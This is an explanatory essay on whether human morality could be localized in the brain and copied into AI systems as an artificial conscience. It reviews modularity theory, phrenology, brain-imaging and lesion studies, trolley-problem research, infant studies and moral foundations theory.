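# Whether human morality could be found in a brain region and copied into software as an artificial conscience

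## What the proposal claims and what it takes for granted

An artificial conscience is a software component that evaluates an artificial intelligence (AI) system's possible actions and steers the system away from those it classifies as wrong. Programmers have built several without brain data. The proposal examined here is instead to find the part of the human brain that makes moral judgements, work out how it makes them, and install that method in AI systems as code.

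The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and its appeal is easy to see. Engineers who want a machine that is both very capable and well behaved have one working specimen to look at. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of ways to use neuroscience in designing safer AI, makes the case in roughly those terms. Humans are the only agents known to have general intelligence. They cope with situations unlike any they have met before, explore the world safely and cooperate, and they owe these abilities to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. The Moonshot Alignment Program's *Neuroscience-Based Alignment research guide* applies the thought to morals: many humans pair general intelligence with morality, so a mechanism that joins the two exists, and perhaps somebody can copy it. ("Many" is an honest word there. Plenty of capable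 people behave abominably, so the copyist would have to choose the specimen with care.)

Hardly anyone defends the literal plan of finding morality in a brain region and copying it into software. The Moonshot guide asks for designs loosely inspired by the brain rather than a replica, saying that the data for a replica do not exist. The alignment researchers Steven Byrnes and Cameron Berg would draw on the mechanisms that make people care about one another rather than copy finished moral judgments. The literal plan is still worth examining because each of these milder plans keeps some of its assumptions.

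### Four claims and a lost wallet

The proposal works only if four things are true:

1. Location: moral judgement happens in an identifiable part of the brain.
2. Dedication: that part does moral work and little else.
3. Readability: researchers can recover its workings in enough detail to write them as a program.
4. Transfer: the program would still do its job inside a system that is not a human being.

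People tend to infer each claim from the one before it, but none of these inferences is reliable. Suppose a woman finds a wallet on a station bench, decides that keeping it would be wrong, and hands it in. If a scanner could trace her decision to one thumbnail-sized patch of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, the location claim would be true. But the same patch might be just as active when she chooses a sandwich, because it compares options of any kind. The dedication claim would then be false, and an engineer who copied the patch would have only a general system for comparing options. Whatever made the wallet a moral matter would have come from elsewhere in her brain.

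Now suppose the patch is active for the wallet and quiet for the sandwich and every other choice with nothing moral in it. The engineer knows that the judgement happens there and that nothing else does, so dedication is true. But readability is false, because the engineer still cannot say what rule produces the judgement. For example, the engineer cannot say whether the verdict would change if the wallet were empty or if, the week before, its owner had robbed the person making the choice.

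Suppose, finally, that somebody does write out the rule, which is to picture the owner discovering the loss, feel some of the owner's distress, and reject whatever causes it. The rule works in the woman because she can feel distress. It would not work in software that manages a warehouse, because that software has never had distress to use as an input. In this case the rule would be readable from the brain but would not transfer to the software.

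If no single brain region produces morality, an engineer could still copy more of the brain, up to the whole of it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which covers artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities as broad as a person's), reports that Eth proposed in 2017 to emulate entire brains in software, preferably those of particularly moral people. The result would be something like a whole person running on a computer, rather than a conscience that could be installed as a part. The review also cautions that an emulated brain might not stay moral, because its surroundings and abilities would differ from the original's. A looser, brain-inspired design might lack even the safeguards that an exact copy would keep.

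*Position Paper* (2025), on what sort of alignment to expect from AGI agents, argues that designers should look at evolution and development as well as at brains, and that an agent should learn ethical principles from the start of its training rather than have them added after the base model is finished. If that is right, a conscience installed late may conflict with what the system has already learned.

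### Judging, caring and acting

"Morality" covers several things, which the wallet example helps to distinguish. Moral judgement is deciding that an act or a person is right or wrong, for example that keeping the wallet would be theft. Moral motivation is the inclination to act on that judgement. Moral behaviour is what the person then does, for whatever reason. The woman may have handed the wallet in because she noticed a camera. Conscience combines judgement of one's own conduct with the motivation to act on that judgement.

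A person can know moral norms without following them. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts*, which pools many brain-imaging studies, cites older reports of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients behaved irresponsibly and inappropriately, even though their general thinking was normal and they could still state the moral norms they were breaking. Software that copied only what let them state the norms would not necessarily follow them.

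The popular press tends to blur the distinction. In March 2026 the magazine Nautilus ran the headline *Is This Where Morality Lives in the Brain?*, a short version of the location claim. The research behind it dealt only with people who hold others to standards they do not apply to themselves. According to PsyPost's *The neuroscience of hypocrisy points to a communication breakdown in the brain*, such people probably understand right and wrong perfectly well but fail to bring that understanding to their own choices.

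Software might not need a motive to act on moral judgments, because a component with the power to veto actions could be enough. But then only the capacity to judge would come from the brain, and ordinary programming would supply the rest of the conscience. In people, the link between judgment and action is also biological. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, reports that turning moral norms into behaviour involves changes in how the frontal areas for self-control communicate with the areas that assign value.

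The philosopher Patricia Churchland, quoted in The Next Web (2020), attributes conscience to two sets of brain circuits, one for sociality and self-care and one for taking in the norms of the surrounding society. Development, imitation and learning then shape instincts into particular habits. On that account, copying an adult's conscience would mean copying the customs of the place where the adult grew up.

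### Two things called a module

A software module is a piece of code with defined inputs and outputs. A programmer can move it from one program to another, and it will run as long as the new program supplies the right inputs. In psychology, a module is a mental mechanism specialised for one kind of problem, with little access to information from the rest of the mind. The proposal works only if a psychological module for morality can be transferred to a new system and still function, as a software module can.

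The philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the psychological sense of "module" in 1983. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised 2025), he listed nine marks and counted a system as modular if it showed most of them to an appreciable degree. A module has a narrow subject matter. It runs whether or not the person wants it to, and it is fast, taking half a second or less. The person has little conscious access to its intermediate steps. Its outputs are "shallow", meaning that they take little computation and are fairly general, such as the concept of a dog but not that of a proton. It has fixed neural circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops at a characteristic pace.

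The ninth mark is the most important. Fodor called it informational encapsulation, meaning that while the system works, it can use only its input and its own private store of information. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because their arrowheads point in different directions. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the measurement never reaches the visual system.

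In Fodor's account, encapsulation is the closest thing to the clean boundary of a software module, and moral judgement does not obviously have it. Fodor thought perception and language were modular, but that the "central" systems that settle beliefs and do practical reasoning were not, because anything a person knows can turn out to be relevant there. The woman's verdict on the wallet could change if she learned that it was her brother's, or that a psychologist had planted it. It is hard to see how a module's private store could hold all such facts. Fodor was pessimistic about the study of central systems in general, because he thought science makes progress where it can isolate a subsystem that behaves roughly the same alone as in place, and he expected to find no such subsystems among them.

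Later theorists kept the term "module" but relaxed its conditions. Peter Carruthers argued in 2006 that the whole mind, including reasoning, is modular, but he dropped encapsulation and allowed modules to share parts. Barrett and Kurzban's *Modularity in cognition* (2006) requires only functional specialisation. These looser conditions make a moral module much more plausible but much less useful to an engineer, because a mechanism that shares half its circuitry with its neighbours cannot be expected to work when copied on its own.

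Fodor's stricter idea of location helps keep the four claims apart. The encyclopedia defines a system as strongly localised if its circuitry is both fairly circumscribed and reserved for that system alone. Even the favourite examples do not clearly meet the second condition. The fusiform face area, which researchers once took to be reserved for faces, also responds to cars and birds. Broca's area, long thought to be dedicated to speech production, also helps with recognising and sequencing actions. These cases do not settle anything about morality, but if face recognition has no dedicated circuitry, it would be a little surprising to find such circuitry for fairness.

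Even if a moral module met all of Fodor's conditions, its inputs would still arrive as firing patterns from particular neurons, and its outputs would have an effect only through the neurons that receive them. Someone would have to discover how this interface works, because a brain module doesn't come with a description of its interface as a software module does.

### Gall's organ of moral sense

The search for a moral part of the brain is more than two hundred years old. The physician Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828) divided the mind into 27 faculties, each with its own organ in the brain. He thought humans shared 19 of them with animals and that the other eight were unique to humans. *The Pseudoscience of Phrenology* (Bauerle, 2026) reproduces Gall's list, in which the 24th faculty is moral sense, together with good nature and compassion. *Johann Gaspar Spurzheim*, a biography of Gall's pupil,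 adds conscience to the same entry. Gall believed that a well-used organ grew and pushed out the skull above it, so an examiner could judge a person's character by feeling the skull. Spurzheim popularized the theory under the name phrenology.

Gall's evidence was mostly anecdotal. Bauerle recounts that Gall placed the tendency to murder above the ears because he had noticed a prominence there in the skulls of carnivores, a student who enjoyed torturing animals, an executioner and a butcher. The list of faculties and organs also kept changing. *Franz Joseph Gall's non‐cortical faculties and their organs* (Eling and Finger, 2019) shows that Gall had assigned several faculties to the brainstem before he published in Paris. Spurzheim then raised the total to 35, with benevolence and conscientiousness as separate organs, so the two founders disagreed on whether the moral sense was one faculty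 or two.

The French physiologist Pierre Flourens was phrenology's most damaging critic. In *Phrenology Examined*, he reduced the doctrine to two propositions: that the understanding resides only in the brain, and that each faculty has its own organ there. He thought the first was unoriginal and the second probably false. His experiments of 1822 tied the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, to coordinated movement and the cortex to intelligence and perception, but found no regions for particular mental traits. According to Bauerle, this nearly ended discussion of localisation for forty years. But Flourens had gone too far. Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke later traced losses of language to damage in particular places, roughly around the ear, whereas phrenologists had put the organ of language below the eye.

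In *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*, Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018) rigorously tested the claim that bumps on the head reflect mental faculties. They used magnetic resonance scans of 5,724 people to measure the curvature of each scalp at 40,962 points, then compared it with facts about each person's life that stood in for Gall's faculties. They found no significant effects. Their stand-in for moral sense was having a job in charity, but they left it out of the results because so few participants had one. Gall's claim about a moral organ therefore remains untested.

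Phrenologists made two mistakes. They tried to read the brain from the skull, which reveals next to nothing about it, and they assumed that the brain has a compartment for each character trait named in everyday language. Gall distinguished faculties by their subject matter, such as music or mathematics, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Modularity* finds the same idea in modern talk of domain specificity. Brain scanners correct the first mistake but not the second. Anyone who uses one to look for the moral region still assumes that "moral" corresponds to a real division in the brain.

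### The regions and the methods

Six areas come up again and again in the modern evidence.

| Region | Where it lies | What researchers mainly link it to |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) | Low in the middle of the frontal lobes | Assigning value to options; emotion in decisions |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) | Upper outer side of the frontal lobes | Self-control, problem-solving, applying rules |
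| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC) | Upper part of the frontal lobes, near the midline | Thinking about other people's minds |
| Temporoparietal junction (TPJ) | Towards the back and side of the brain | Other people's beliefs and intentions |
| Amygdala | Deep in the temporal lobe | Emotional reactions and learning from them |
| Hypothalamus | At the base of the brain | Hunger, thirst, hormones and other inborn drives |

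Unlike the other regions, the hypothalamus is not among the 17 that Pascual, Rodrigues and Gallardo-Pujol (2013) tabulated from the literature on moral judgement in *How does morality work in the brain?*. This matters because Byrnes traces social drives to it. The labels in the right-hand column are also less certain than the table suggests. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique, discusses six patients whose damage is ventromedial in one researcher's description but partly dorsolateral in another's scheme. The two classifications have opposite implications for the theory in question.

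Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Pascal Molenberghs described one such experiment in *Is there a moral center in our brain?* (The Conversation, 2015). His group had people give electric shocks to others and saw more activity on both sides of the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes involved in feelings of displeasure. The experiment shows that this area is active when people do harm, but not that they need it to judge harm wrong, or that it is less active during other unpleasant experiences, such as eating a bad meal.

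Imaging can also detect information in patterns of brain activity. UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns* describes a 2023 study of 64 people in which a statistical model used brain activity to predict which kind of moral violation a person was judging. The model could identify the topic of a judgement, but not the procedure the person used to reach a verdict.

In lesion studies, researchers infer what a brain region contributes from what people can no longer do after it is damaged. This is better evidence that a region is necessary for an ability, but poor evidence that the region is dedicated to it, since a flat battery silences a car's radio without being part of the radio. Damage from strokes and tumours also doesn't follow anatomical borders, and damage from other diseases can be even more diffuse. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors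 and orbitofrontal atrophy*, a 2025 study of dementia patients, found that those less averse to harming others had thinner cortex in and around the right vmPFC, with a strong trend in the same direction on the left. Dementia thins other areas too, so the link is only suggestive.

Stimulation lets researchers intervene in healthy brains. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) disturbs a region with magnetic pulses through the skull, and a related technique passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. In a 2015 experiment described in The Conversation, TMS over the dlPFC led people to choose milder punishments for wrongdoers and to give more weight to the damage done than to what the offender intended. The region therefore causally affects punishment decisions, but the experiment doesn't show what it computes or what else it does. Ordinary TMS acts mainly near the brain's surface,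 so it can't directly reach the amygdala or hypothalamus. A newer method, temporal interference, crosses high-frequency currents to reach deeper tissue, and the 2026 hypocrisy study used it on 52 people.

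## The view that the brain has a dedicated moral faculty

Some psychologists and philosophers think that everyone is born with a mental faculty specialised for moral judgement. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, argue for such a faculty and say that it produces judgements from the causes and consequences of actions. This view is the most favourable to the plan of copying a conscience into software. If it is true, so is the dedication claim, and readability looks promising because some of the view's supporters have tried to write down the faculty's rules.

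Modern proponents of a moral faculty took the idea from linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that humans have an innate capacity for language and that all languages share certain principles, a "universal grammar". In 1971 the political philosopher John Rawls compared a person's sense of justice with a speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. John Mikhail, a legal scholar who worked with Chomsky for a year as a graduate student, built a research programme on that comparison and called it universal moral grammar. The psychologist Marc Hauser wrote of a "moral organ". He used "organ" in Chomsky's sense, for a system that develops in everybody and does a particular job, wherever in the brain its parts lie, whereas Gall had used the word for a piece of tissue.

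### What morality might share with grammar

English speakers can tell at once that "the dog chased the cat" is a sentence and "dog the cat chased the" is not, though few can say which rule the second breaks. Moral judgement often looks similar. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with two forms of birth control and no regrets. Most people quickly condemned the pair but struggled to say why, since the story had ruled out the usual reasons (Science, 2008). Haidt attributes this to emotion rather than to a hidden moral grammar, but his finding is consistent with both explanations.

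Cushman and Greene (2011) point out that ordinary moral judgements often match the principles of philosophers and lawyers, even in their nuances, and even among people who are unaware of those principles. Psychologists used to assume that people reach moral verdicts by applying principles they could state if asked. The mismatch between what people judge and what they can explain is the best argument for the analogy with language. Parents can't teach a rule that they can't put into words, so if their children follow it anyway, perhaps the children were born with it, or at least with a strong readiness to acquire it. Chomsky argued similarly that the speech children hear is too patchy for them to work out grammar from it alone.

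If the analogy holds, moral judgement should also appear early in life, before much teaching, and its basic principles should be the same in every culture, however much customs differ.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby offered different evidence for a specialised mechanism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes experiments in which people looked for violations of a rule. They made the usual mistakes when the rule linked numbers and colours, but did better when it said that people below a certain age may not drink alcohol. Cosmides and Tooby inferred that moral judgement evolved as a separate capacity and is not just general reasoning applied to moral subjects. But a drinking age is more a legal matter than a moral one. Most people are also far more familiar with drinking ages than with rules about numbers and colours, which could explain why they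 did better.

### From a story to a verdict

Mikhail's contribution was to set out what a moral grammar would have to compute. He and Hauser both point out, in the Science article, that nobody can react to an act, with emotion or with reason, before working out who did what to whom, whether anyone got hurt and whether the harm was intentional. Stories rarely spell all this out. Mikhail's procedure therefore turns the story into a structured description and only then applies moral rules to it. It has five steps:

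1. Time: put the events in order, including any that the story leaves the reader to fill in.
2. Causes: link the events. Throwing a switch turns a train, the train strikes a man, and the blow kills him.
3. Good and bad effects: count a death as bad and the prevention of a death as good.
4. Intentions: assume, unless the story suggests otherwise, that the person is aiming at the good effect. Whatever has to happen for that effect to come about is a means. Anything else the person foresees is a side effect.
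5. Duties: look for acts of a forbidden kind. Mikhail takes two kinds from the law, homicide and battery, which is touching or striking people without their consent.

The procedure forbids intentional homicide and intentional battery. It also includes the doctrine of double effect, an old principle of moral philosophy that permits a harmful act if the harm is neither the person's goal nor the means to it, its good results outweigh the bad, and no better option is available.

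Philosophers test such principles on the trolley cases. In the version Hauser's group used, Denise is a passenger on a runaway train that will hit five people. She can turn it onto a side track, where it will hit one person. Frank is standing on a footbridge above a similar train. He can save the five only by shoving a heavy man off the bridge into its path.

| | Denise turns the train | Frank shoves the man |
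|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The train turns, then hits one man | The man falls, then the train hits him and stops |
| What saves the five | The train leaves their track | The man's body stops the train |
| Effects | Five people live, one dies | Five people live, one dies |
| Harm to the one man | Side effect | Means |
| Verdict | Permissible | Forbidden |

We can check the fourth row by imagining each case without the victim. Denise's plan would still work if nobody were on the side track, but Frank's plan depends on the heavy man. A program that only counted deaths would permit both acts, because the numbers are the same.

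This theory of moral judgement is closer to code than any other. A programmer could write its last step in an afternoon. The program would reject an act that uses battery or homicide as a goal or a means, and would otherwise accept the act if the good outweighs the bad and no better option is available. The result would be readable in the sense the proposal needs, and the rules contain nothing specific to neurons.

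The earlier steps are much harder because they draw on general knowledge of the world. To classify Frank's shove as a means, a system has to know that a heavy body can stop a train. Some survey participants refused to believe this, and others assumed that the five would hear the train and get out of the way. Each of these beliefs changes the causal structure of the case and so may change the verdict. Fodor's difficulty with central systems applies here too, because although the rules may be few and self-contained, the process that prepares their input needs access to most of what a person knows.

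### How well the rules fit

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, presented the trolley cases to about 5,000 website visitors. Of those who saw Denise's case first, 89% called her act permissible. Of those who saw Frank's case first, 11% called his act permissible. Mikhail's procedure gives the majority's answer in both cases.

But double effect is only one possible explanation. Frank's act also differs from Denise's because he lays hands on his victim and exposes him to a new danger, rather than redirecting an existing one. To test the doctrine separately from these differences, the researchers wrote two more stories in which Ned and Oscar each throw a switch that sends the train round a loop of track. In Ned's story, a heavy man is on the loop and his body will slow the train, so the harm to him is a means. In Oscar's, a heavy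 object will slow the train and a man is standing in front of it, so the harm to him is a side effect. Among respondents, 56% judged Ned's act permissible and 72% judged Oscar's permissible.

The difference is statistically solid and runs in the direction the doctrine predicts, but it is only 16 percentage points, compared with 78 between Denise and Frank. Most of the larger gap must therefore come from something else, presumably the physical contact, the new threat, or both. A worse problem for anyone who wants to use the rules as code is that a program that strictly followed double effect would forbid Ned's act, which a majority allowed. Perhaps people consider harm worse when it is used as a means, but do not consider it forbidden. A graded rule would fit the figures better, but someone would have to find out how much weight each factor carries.

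The survey gives stronger evidence that people often can't explain their moral judgments. The researchers collected 597 pairs of justifications from people who had approved of Denise's act and condemned Frank's. They set aside 267 that were blank or relied on added assumptions. Of the remaining 330, 70% did not mention any factual difference between the stories that could account for the contrasting verdicts. The test was generous, because any real difference counted, even a morally irrelevant one such as the sex of the person acting. Respondents who had read some moral philosophy did better, but only 41% of them passed, compared with 27% of the others.

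The evidence on Ned and Oscar is thin. Only 5.8% of people who judged both stories in one session judged them differently. The researchers therefore wrote to people who had seen just one of the stories and showed them the other, on average 20 weeks later. This produced 68 people who judged the cases differently, but only 23 of them gave justifications that both coders thought usable. Twenty of the 23 could not explain the difference. The 5.8% figure also slightly weakens the comparison with grammar, because a speaker who sees a good sentence next to a bad one doesn't usually stop noticing that the bad one is bad.

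People can also state some of the moral principles they use. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, studied three: that harm by action is worse than harm by omission, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm involving physical contact is worse than harm without it. Each participant judged 32 scenarios, including two controls. When people explained their judgements, they generally appealed to the principles about action and contact, but not to the one about means and side effects. So only that last principle resembles a rule of grammar, which people can follow without being able to state it. The contact principle, which people do cite, may account for much of the trolley gap.

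The cross-cultural evidence is also uneven. Hauser and colleagues found the Denise–Frank difference in every group large enough to test, whether they divided people by age, sex, religion, education or nationality. Their respondents came from 120 countries, but all of them answered in English, and of those in the Denise–Frank comparison, more than four in five were from the United States and 24 were from India. Hauser told Science in 2008 that fieldwork in remote communities was turning up "a lot of similarity". In 2010 he and Linda Abarbanell published more mixed results from Tseltal-speaking Maya in Mexico. Rural participants judged harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect, as Americans do, but they did not judge harmful actions worse than harmful omissions. This suggests that the distinction between means and side effects, which people struggle to state, may be widespread, and that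 the distinction between actions and omissions, which they readily cite, depends partly on upbringing.

### Could children learn it instead?

The philosopher Jesse Prinz accepts that every society has moral rules but doubts that people are born with them. In *Is Morality Innate?* (2007), he calls the evidence for an inborn moral faculty unpersuasive and says the idea appeals to people because it makes humans seem nobler and closer to one another. A trait can be universal without being inborn. Every society cooks, for example, but nobody has proposed an inborn faculty for cooking. Prinz argues instead that morality grows out of capacities that evolved for other purposes, such as emotion, memory and the ability to take another person's perspective. Any creature that has those capacities and must live among others will probably develop rules about harm.

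Kim Sterelny, another philosopher, criticized the comparison with language in 2010. Adults don't tell toddlers the rules of grammar, but they often state moral rules to children, explain them, tell stories about people who broke them, and punish or praise children accordingly. Sterelny argues that children learn morality in surroundings that earlier generations have arranged for the purpose, so they need much less built-in knowledge than the moral grammarians suppose. He adds that people use moral principles in public to argue with and persuade one another, whereas rules of grammar have no such use, so speakers lose nothing by being unaware of them.

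This reply works better for "don't hit your sister" than for the distinction between means and side effects, which few parents explain. But a child who is scolded for breaking a cup on purpose and forgiven for knocking it over gets evidence that intention matters. General learning might extract the distinction from many such episodes without anyone stating it. Language models have also weakened confidence that examples cannot teach rules of this kind, since they have learned to produce grammatical text without a built-in grammar (although from vastly more text than any child hears).

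If Prinz and Sterelny are right, there is no inborn moral organ to copy, but learning might still produce a specialised one. Reading is too recent for humans to have evolved a faculty for it, yet literate adults develop a patch of cortex that responds strongly to written words. A moral equivalent would be a real part of the brain, though its contents would come from one person's upbringing.

### Babies and helpful puppets

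Researchers have looked for signs of moral judgement in babies, who have had little time to be taught it. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published the best-known experiment in 2007. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below and another pushed it back down. When offered both characters afterwards, 26 of 28 babies aged six or ten months reached for the helper.

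Many follow-up studies reported similar preferences. According to *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, infants as young as three months attend selectively to helpers, and within their first year they evaluate characters by their helpful or unhelpful states of mind rather than by the outcomes they cause. Evaluating characters by their states of mind would parallel step four of Mikhail's procedure. UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts* reports a study in which five-day-old babies preferred friendly interactions to unfriendly ones. Hamlin, who worked on the study, says the finding could reveal something important about human nature.

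The largest test of the original result did not reproduce it. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a coordinated replication by Kelsey Lucca and many colleagues, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and analyzed data from 567, aged about five and a half to ten and a half months. Of those who saw the hill scene, 49.34% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed a lifeless object instead of a struggling climber, and 55.85% of infants chose the character that pushed it up, which was also not reliably different from chance. *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025), published in the same journal, amended one statistical detail and left the conclusions unchanged.

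A study this large should count for more than the small one that prompted it. But it tested only one scene and one kind of response, so it does not refute every study of infants. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, note that pooled estimates still show an overall preference for helpful characters when the failed replications are included. Their own study used a different scene, in which a bear drops its ball and a rabbit either rolls it back or runs off with it. Over video calls, 22 of 24 eleven-month-olds looked longer at the helpful rabbit. The average looking time was about 10 seconds for the helpful rabbit and 6.6 seconds for the one that took the ball.

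The same researchers then made one rabbit slightly inconsistent. It helped four times and hindered once, or hindered four times and helped once, while the other rabbit always did the opposite of the first one's usual act. The 48 babies in this experiment spent 54% of their looking time on the more helpful rabbit, which was not reliably more than half, although another of the planned analyses did find a preference. The babies gave no clear sign of noticing the change in behaviour. When the inconsistent act came first instead of last, the preference disappeared, so a single lapse was enough to disrupt it.

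Babies' preference for helpers may not be a moral judgement. A baby might like the helper as somebody worth having around, without any view about whether helping is right. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* investigates another possibility, that infants who see one character help another conclude that the two are attached to each other, not that the helper is good. Both responses would be socially useful to the baby, and neither requires a moral faculty.

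### Five foundations

Universal moral grammar deals mostly with harm. Haidt thinks this leaves out much of what people moralise about, and with Craig Joseph he proposed that morality has several inborn foundations. In 2008, Haidt listed them as harm, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and spiritual purity. He compared them to taste buds, which everyone shares even though cuisines differ in how much they rely on each. By then more than 35,000 people had taken his online survey, which suggested that liberals care mainly about harm and fairness while conservatives give weight to all five.

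Haidt and Joseph describe the foundations as inborn learning modules. Each module makes a child quick to learn lessons of a certain kind, rather than supplying finished moral rules, and during childhood it gives rise to more specialised responses that suit the local culture. For example, a child might be born ready to learn that some things are contaminating, and then learn from the neighbours which foods those are. This version answers some of Sterelny's objection because it gives teaching a large role. It also changes what an engineer could copy. Reproducing the five learning modules would create a system prepared to acquire a morality, but the engineer would still have to raise it in a particular culture.

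In 2011 Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland argued that moral foundations theory uses "innate" and "module" too loosely to explain anything. They also thought its list of foundations was contrived, because other virtues belonged on it just as much, and they saw little evidence in neuroscience for the separate brain mechanisms the theory requires. Haidt and Joseph replied that they had never meant modules in Fodor's strict sense. Their reply is a fair defence of the theory as psychology, but modules in the looser sense may not work once an engineer copies them.

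The history of the list gives the critics some support. Dungan and Young (2011) observe that its proponents added a sixth foundation, liberty, because the existing categories did not describe libertarians' moral attitudes well, not because they had found a new mental mechanism. Dungan and Young argue that if the foundations were separate modules, judgements that belong to different foundations might well follow different rules. To the extent that evidence of such differences is lacking, the list may need amending, in their view. The model in the 2023 brain-imaging study could distinguish kinds of violation, which shows that the categories differ somehow in the brain, but this could be because the stories used in the study also differed.

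Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, explain moral judgement without separate foundations. They think it rests on perceived harm, which has a simple template: someone acts intentionally and damages somebody vulnerable. People disagree about morals because they see harm in different acts. Someone who condemns the brother and sister in Haidt's story may believe that they have damaged each other or their family, even if the story says otherwise. If that is correct, one template replaces five modules, and it draws on the same understanding of minds and causes that people use in the rest of social life.

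### Why the rules do not reveal a place

Even if Mikhail's rules, suitably adjusted, predicted every judgement people make, that would not show that part of the brain applies them. Two calculators can give the same answers when one multiplies directly and the other adds repeatedly. Jordan Grafman, a neuroscientist who considers trolley problems too artificial, told Science that people usually judge a new situation by comparing it with one they remember. Someone who remembered enough cases could give the verdicts Mikhail's rules predict without having those rules in their brain in any form.

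If the rules predict human judgement well enough, a programmer can use them whether or not the brain implements them. But the programmer would then be taking them from surveys and law books, as Mikhail largely did, without needing to examine a brain. Mikhail regards legal rules as "a really good first approximation" of the unconscious ones.

If a specialised moral part exists, the procedure suggests that it would have to handle the last step, which forbids certain acts but makes an exception for side effects. Only that step is distinctively moral. People also order events, trace causes and read intentions when they follow a football match, and they weigh good effects against bad when they choose a holiday. So even on the theory most favourable to a moral faculty, most of the processes behind a moral verdict could be general-purpose. Evidence from brain damage hints at the same conclusion,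 since patients with injuries to the vmPFC give unusual answers to the footbridge case but normal ones to many other moral questions.

Hauser saw the problem himself. He told Science that moral judgement probably has its roots in the social behaviour of other primates, yet moral decisions seem to feel different from merely social ones. "How does the brain know it's moral as opposed to just social?" he asked. A set of rules for runaway trains cannot explain this, because the rules apply only after someone has decided that the trains are a moral matter.

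## The view that no brain region is reserved for morality

Since about 2000, neuroscientists have used brain scanners to look for the difference Hauser asked about between moral thought and merely social thought. They show people moral and non-moral material and look for a region that responds only to the moral kind. Young and Dungan (2012), in *Where in the brain is morality?*, reviewed the first decade of this work and concluded that morality is "everywhere and maybe nowhere". It is everywhere because moral judgement uses emotion, an understanding of other minds and much else, which rely on areas all over the brain, and it may be nowhere because nobody has found a region or system used only for morality.

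William Casebeer and Patricia Churchland had already argued in 2003 that moral thinking draws on many brain systems and that a single moral centre was unlikely. In *Deconstructing the brain's moral network*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and Dalgleish describe how, as imaging results accumulated, opinion then shifted from a unique moral faculty towards general processes that also operate outside morality. If this view is right, the location claim is true only in the sense that moral judgement happens in the brain, and the dedication claim is false.

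### The first scanner experiments

The early experiments mostly used sentences. In one, people read about moral violations, such as a man shooting his victim dead, and violations of social rules, such as a man licking a dirty toilet. Another compared moral sentences with statements like "Stones are made of water". The moral sentences produced more activity in the vmPFC.

But a shooting differs from a stone in many ways besides being wrong. It is upsetting, and it involves a victim and a killer with intentions. Researchers tried to remove such differences by matching moral pictures with non-moral ones. One group compared assaults and war scenes with wounds and dangerous animals, chosen to be equally emotional. Another matched the number of people and interactions in the two sets. The vmPFC was still more active for the moral pictures, but the matching was incomplete because an assault, unlike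 a wound, involves an attacker who means to do harm.

Young and Dungan found that the extra activity in these studies was mostly in areas that other research had linked to emotion and to thinking about people, including the vmPFC, the amygdala and the TPJ. They thought the experiments had detected the emotional and social sides of moral thinking, which the controls should have removed.

Some studies have even found that the TPJ and parts of the prefrontal cortex were more active for factual or grammatical choices than for moral ones. Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), who cite these studies in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, attribute the mixed results to the difficulty of designing two tasks that differ only in moral content.

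Researchers then began to study emotion and social thought as parts of moral judgement instead of trying to subtract them. Young's group focused on the right temporoparietal junction. People with more activity there judged accidental harms more leniently, apparently because they gave the person's innocent intentions more weight. But the same area is also active when people explain or predict everyday behaviour that has nothing to do with morality.

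Some neuroscientists think the right temporoparietal junction (TPJ) has a more basic function than thinking about minds, such as attention to the unexpected. To test this, Young and her colleagues had people read stories about expected and unexpected states, some mental and some physical. The right TPJ responded more to the mental states, and whether they were expected made no difference. Young and Dungan take this as evidence that the area specialises in thinking about minds. The dispute continues, but neither side thinks the area specialises in morality.

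The list of mental processes involved in moral judgement has grown to include assigning value, tracing causes, imagining what might have happened instead, self-control and deliberate reasoning. Some neuroscientists see a paradox here, because a "moral brain" that contains everything moral judgement uses is more or less the whole brain, so the term no longer identifies a specific part.

### Only moral judgements, and all of them

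A brain region dedicated to morality would have to respond when someone makes a moral judgement, but show little or no response during a non-moral task that is just as emotional and requires as much thought about other minds and as much weighing of better and worse. Young and Dungan take this logic from the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack. A difference in activity between two tasks shows something about morality only if morality is the only difference between them.

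Suppose people in a brain scanner read that Tom looked through his sister's diary, and are asked whether that was wrong. A good control question might be which page his sister would least want him to see. To answer it, people have to imagine her feelings and rank several bad outcomes, but they don't have to condemn anybody. A region that responded to the first question but not the second would be a serious candidate for one reserved for morality. Even this control is imperfect, because some people will condemn Tom without being asked.

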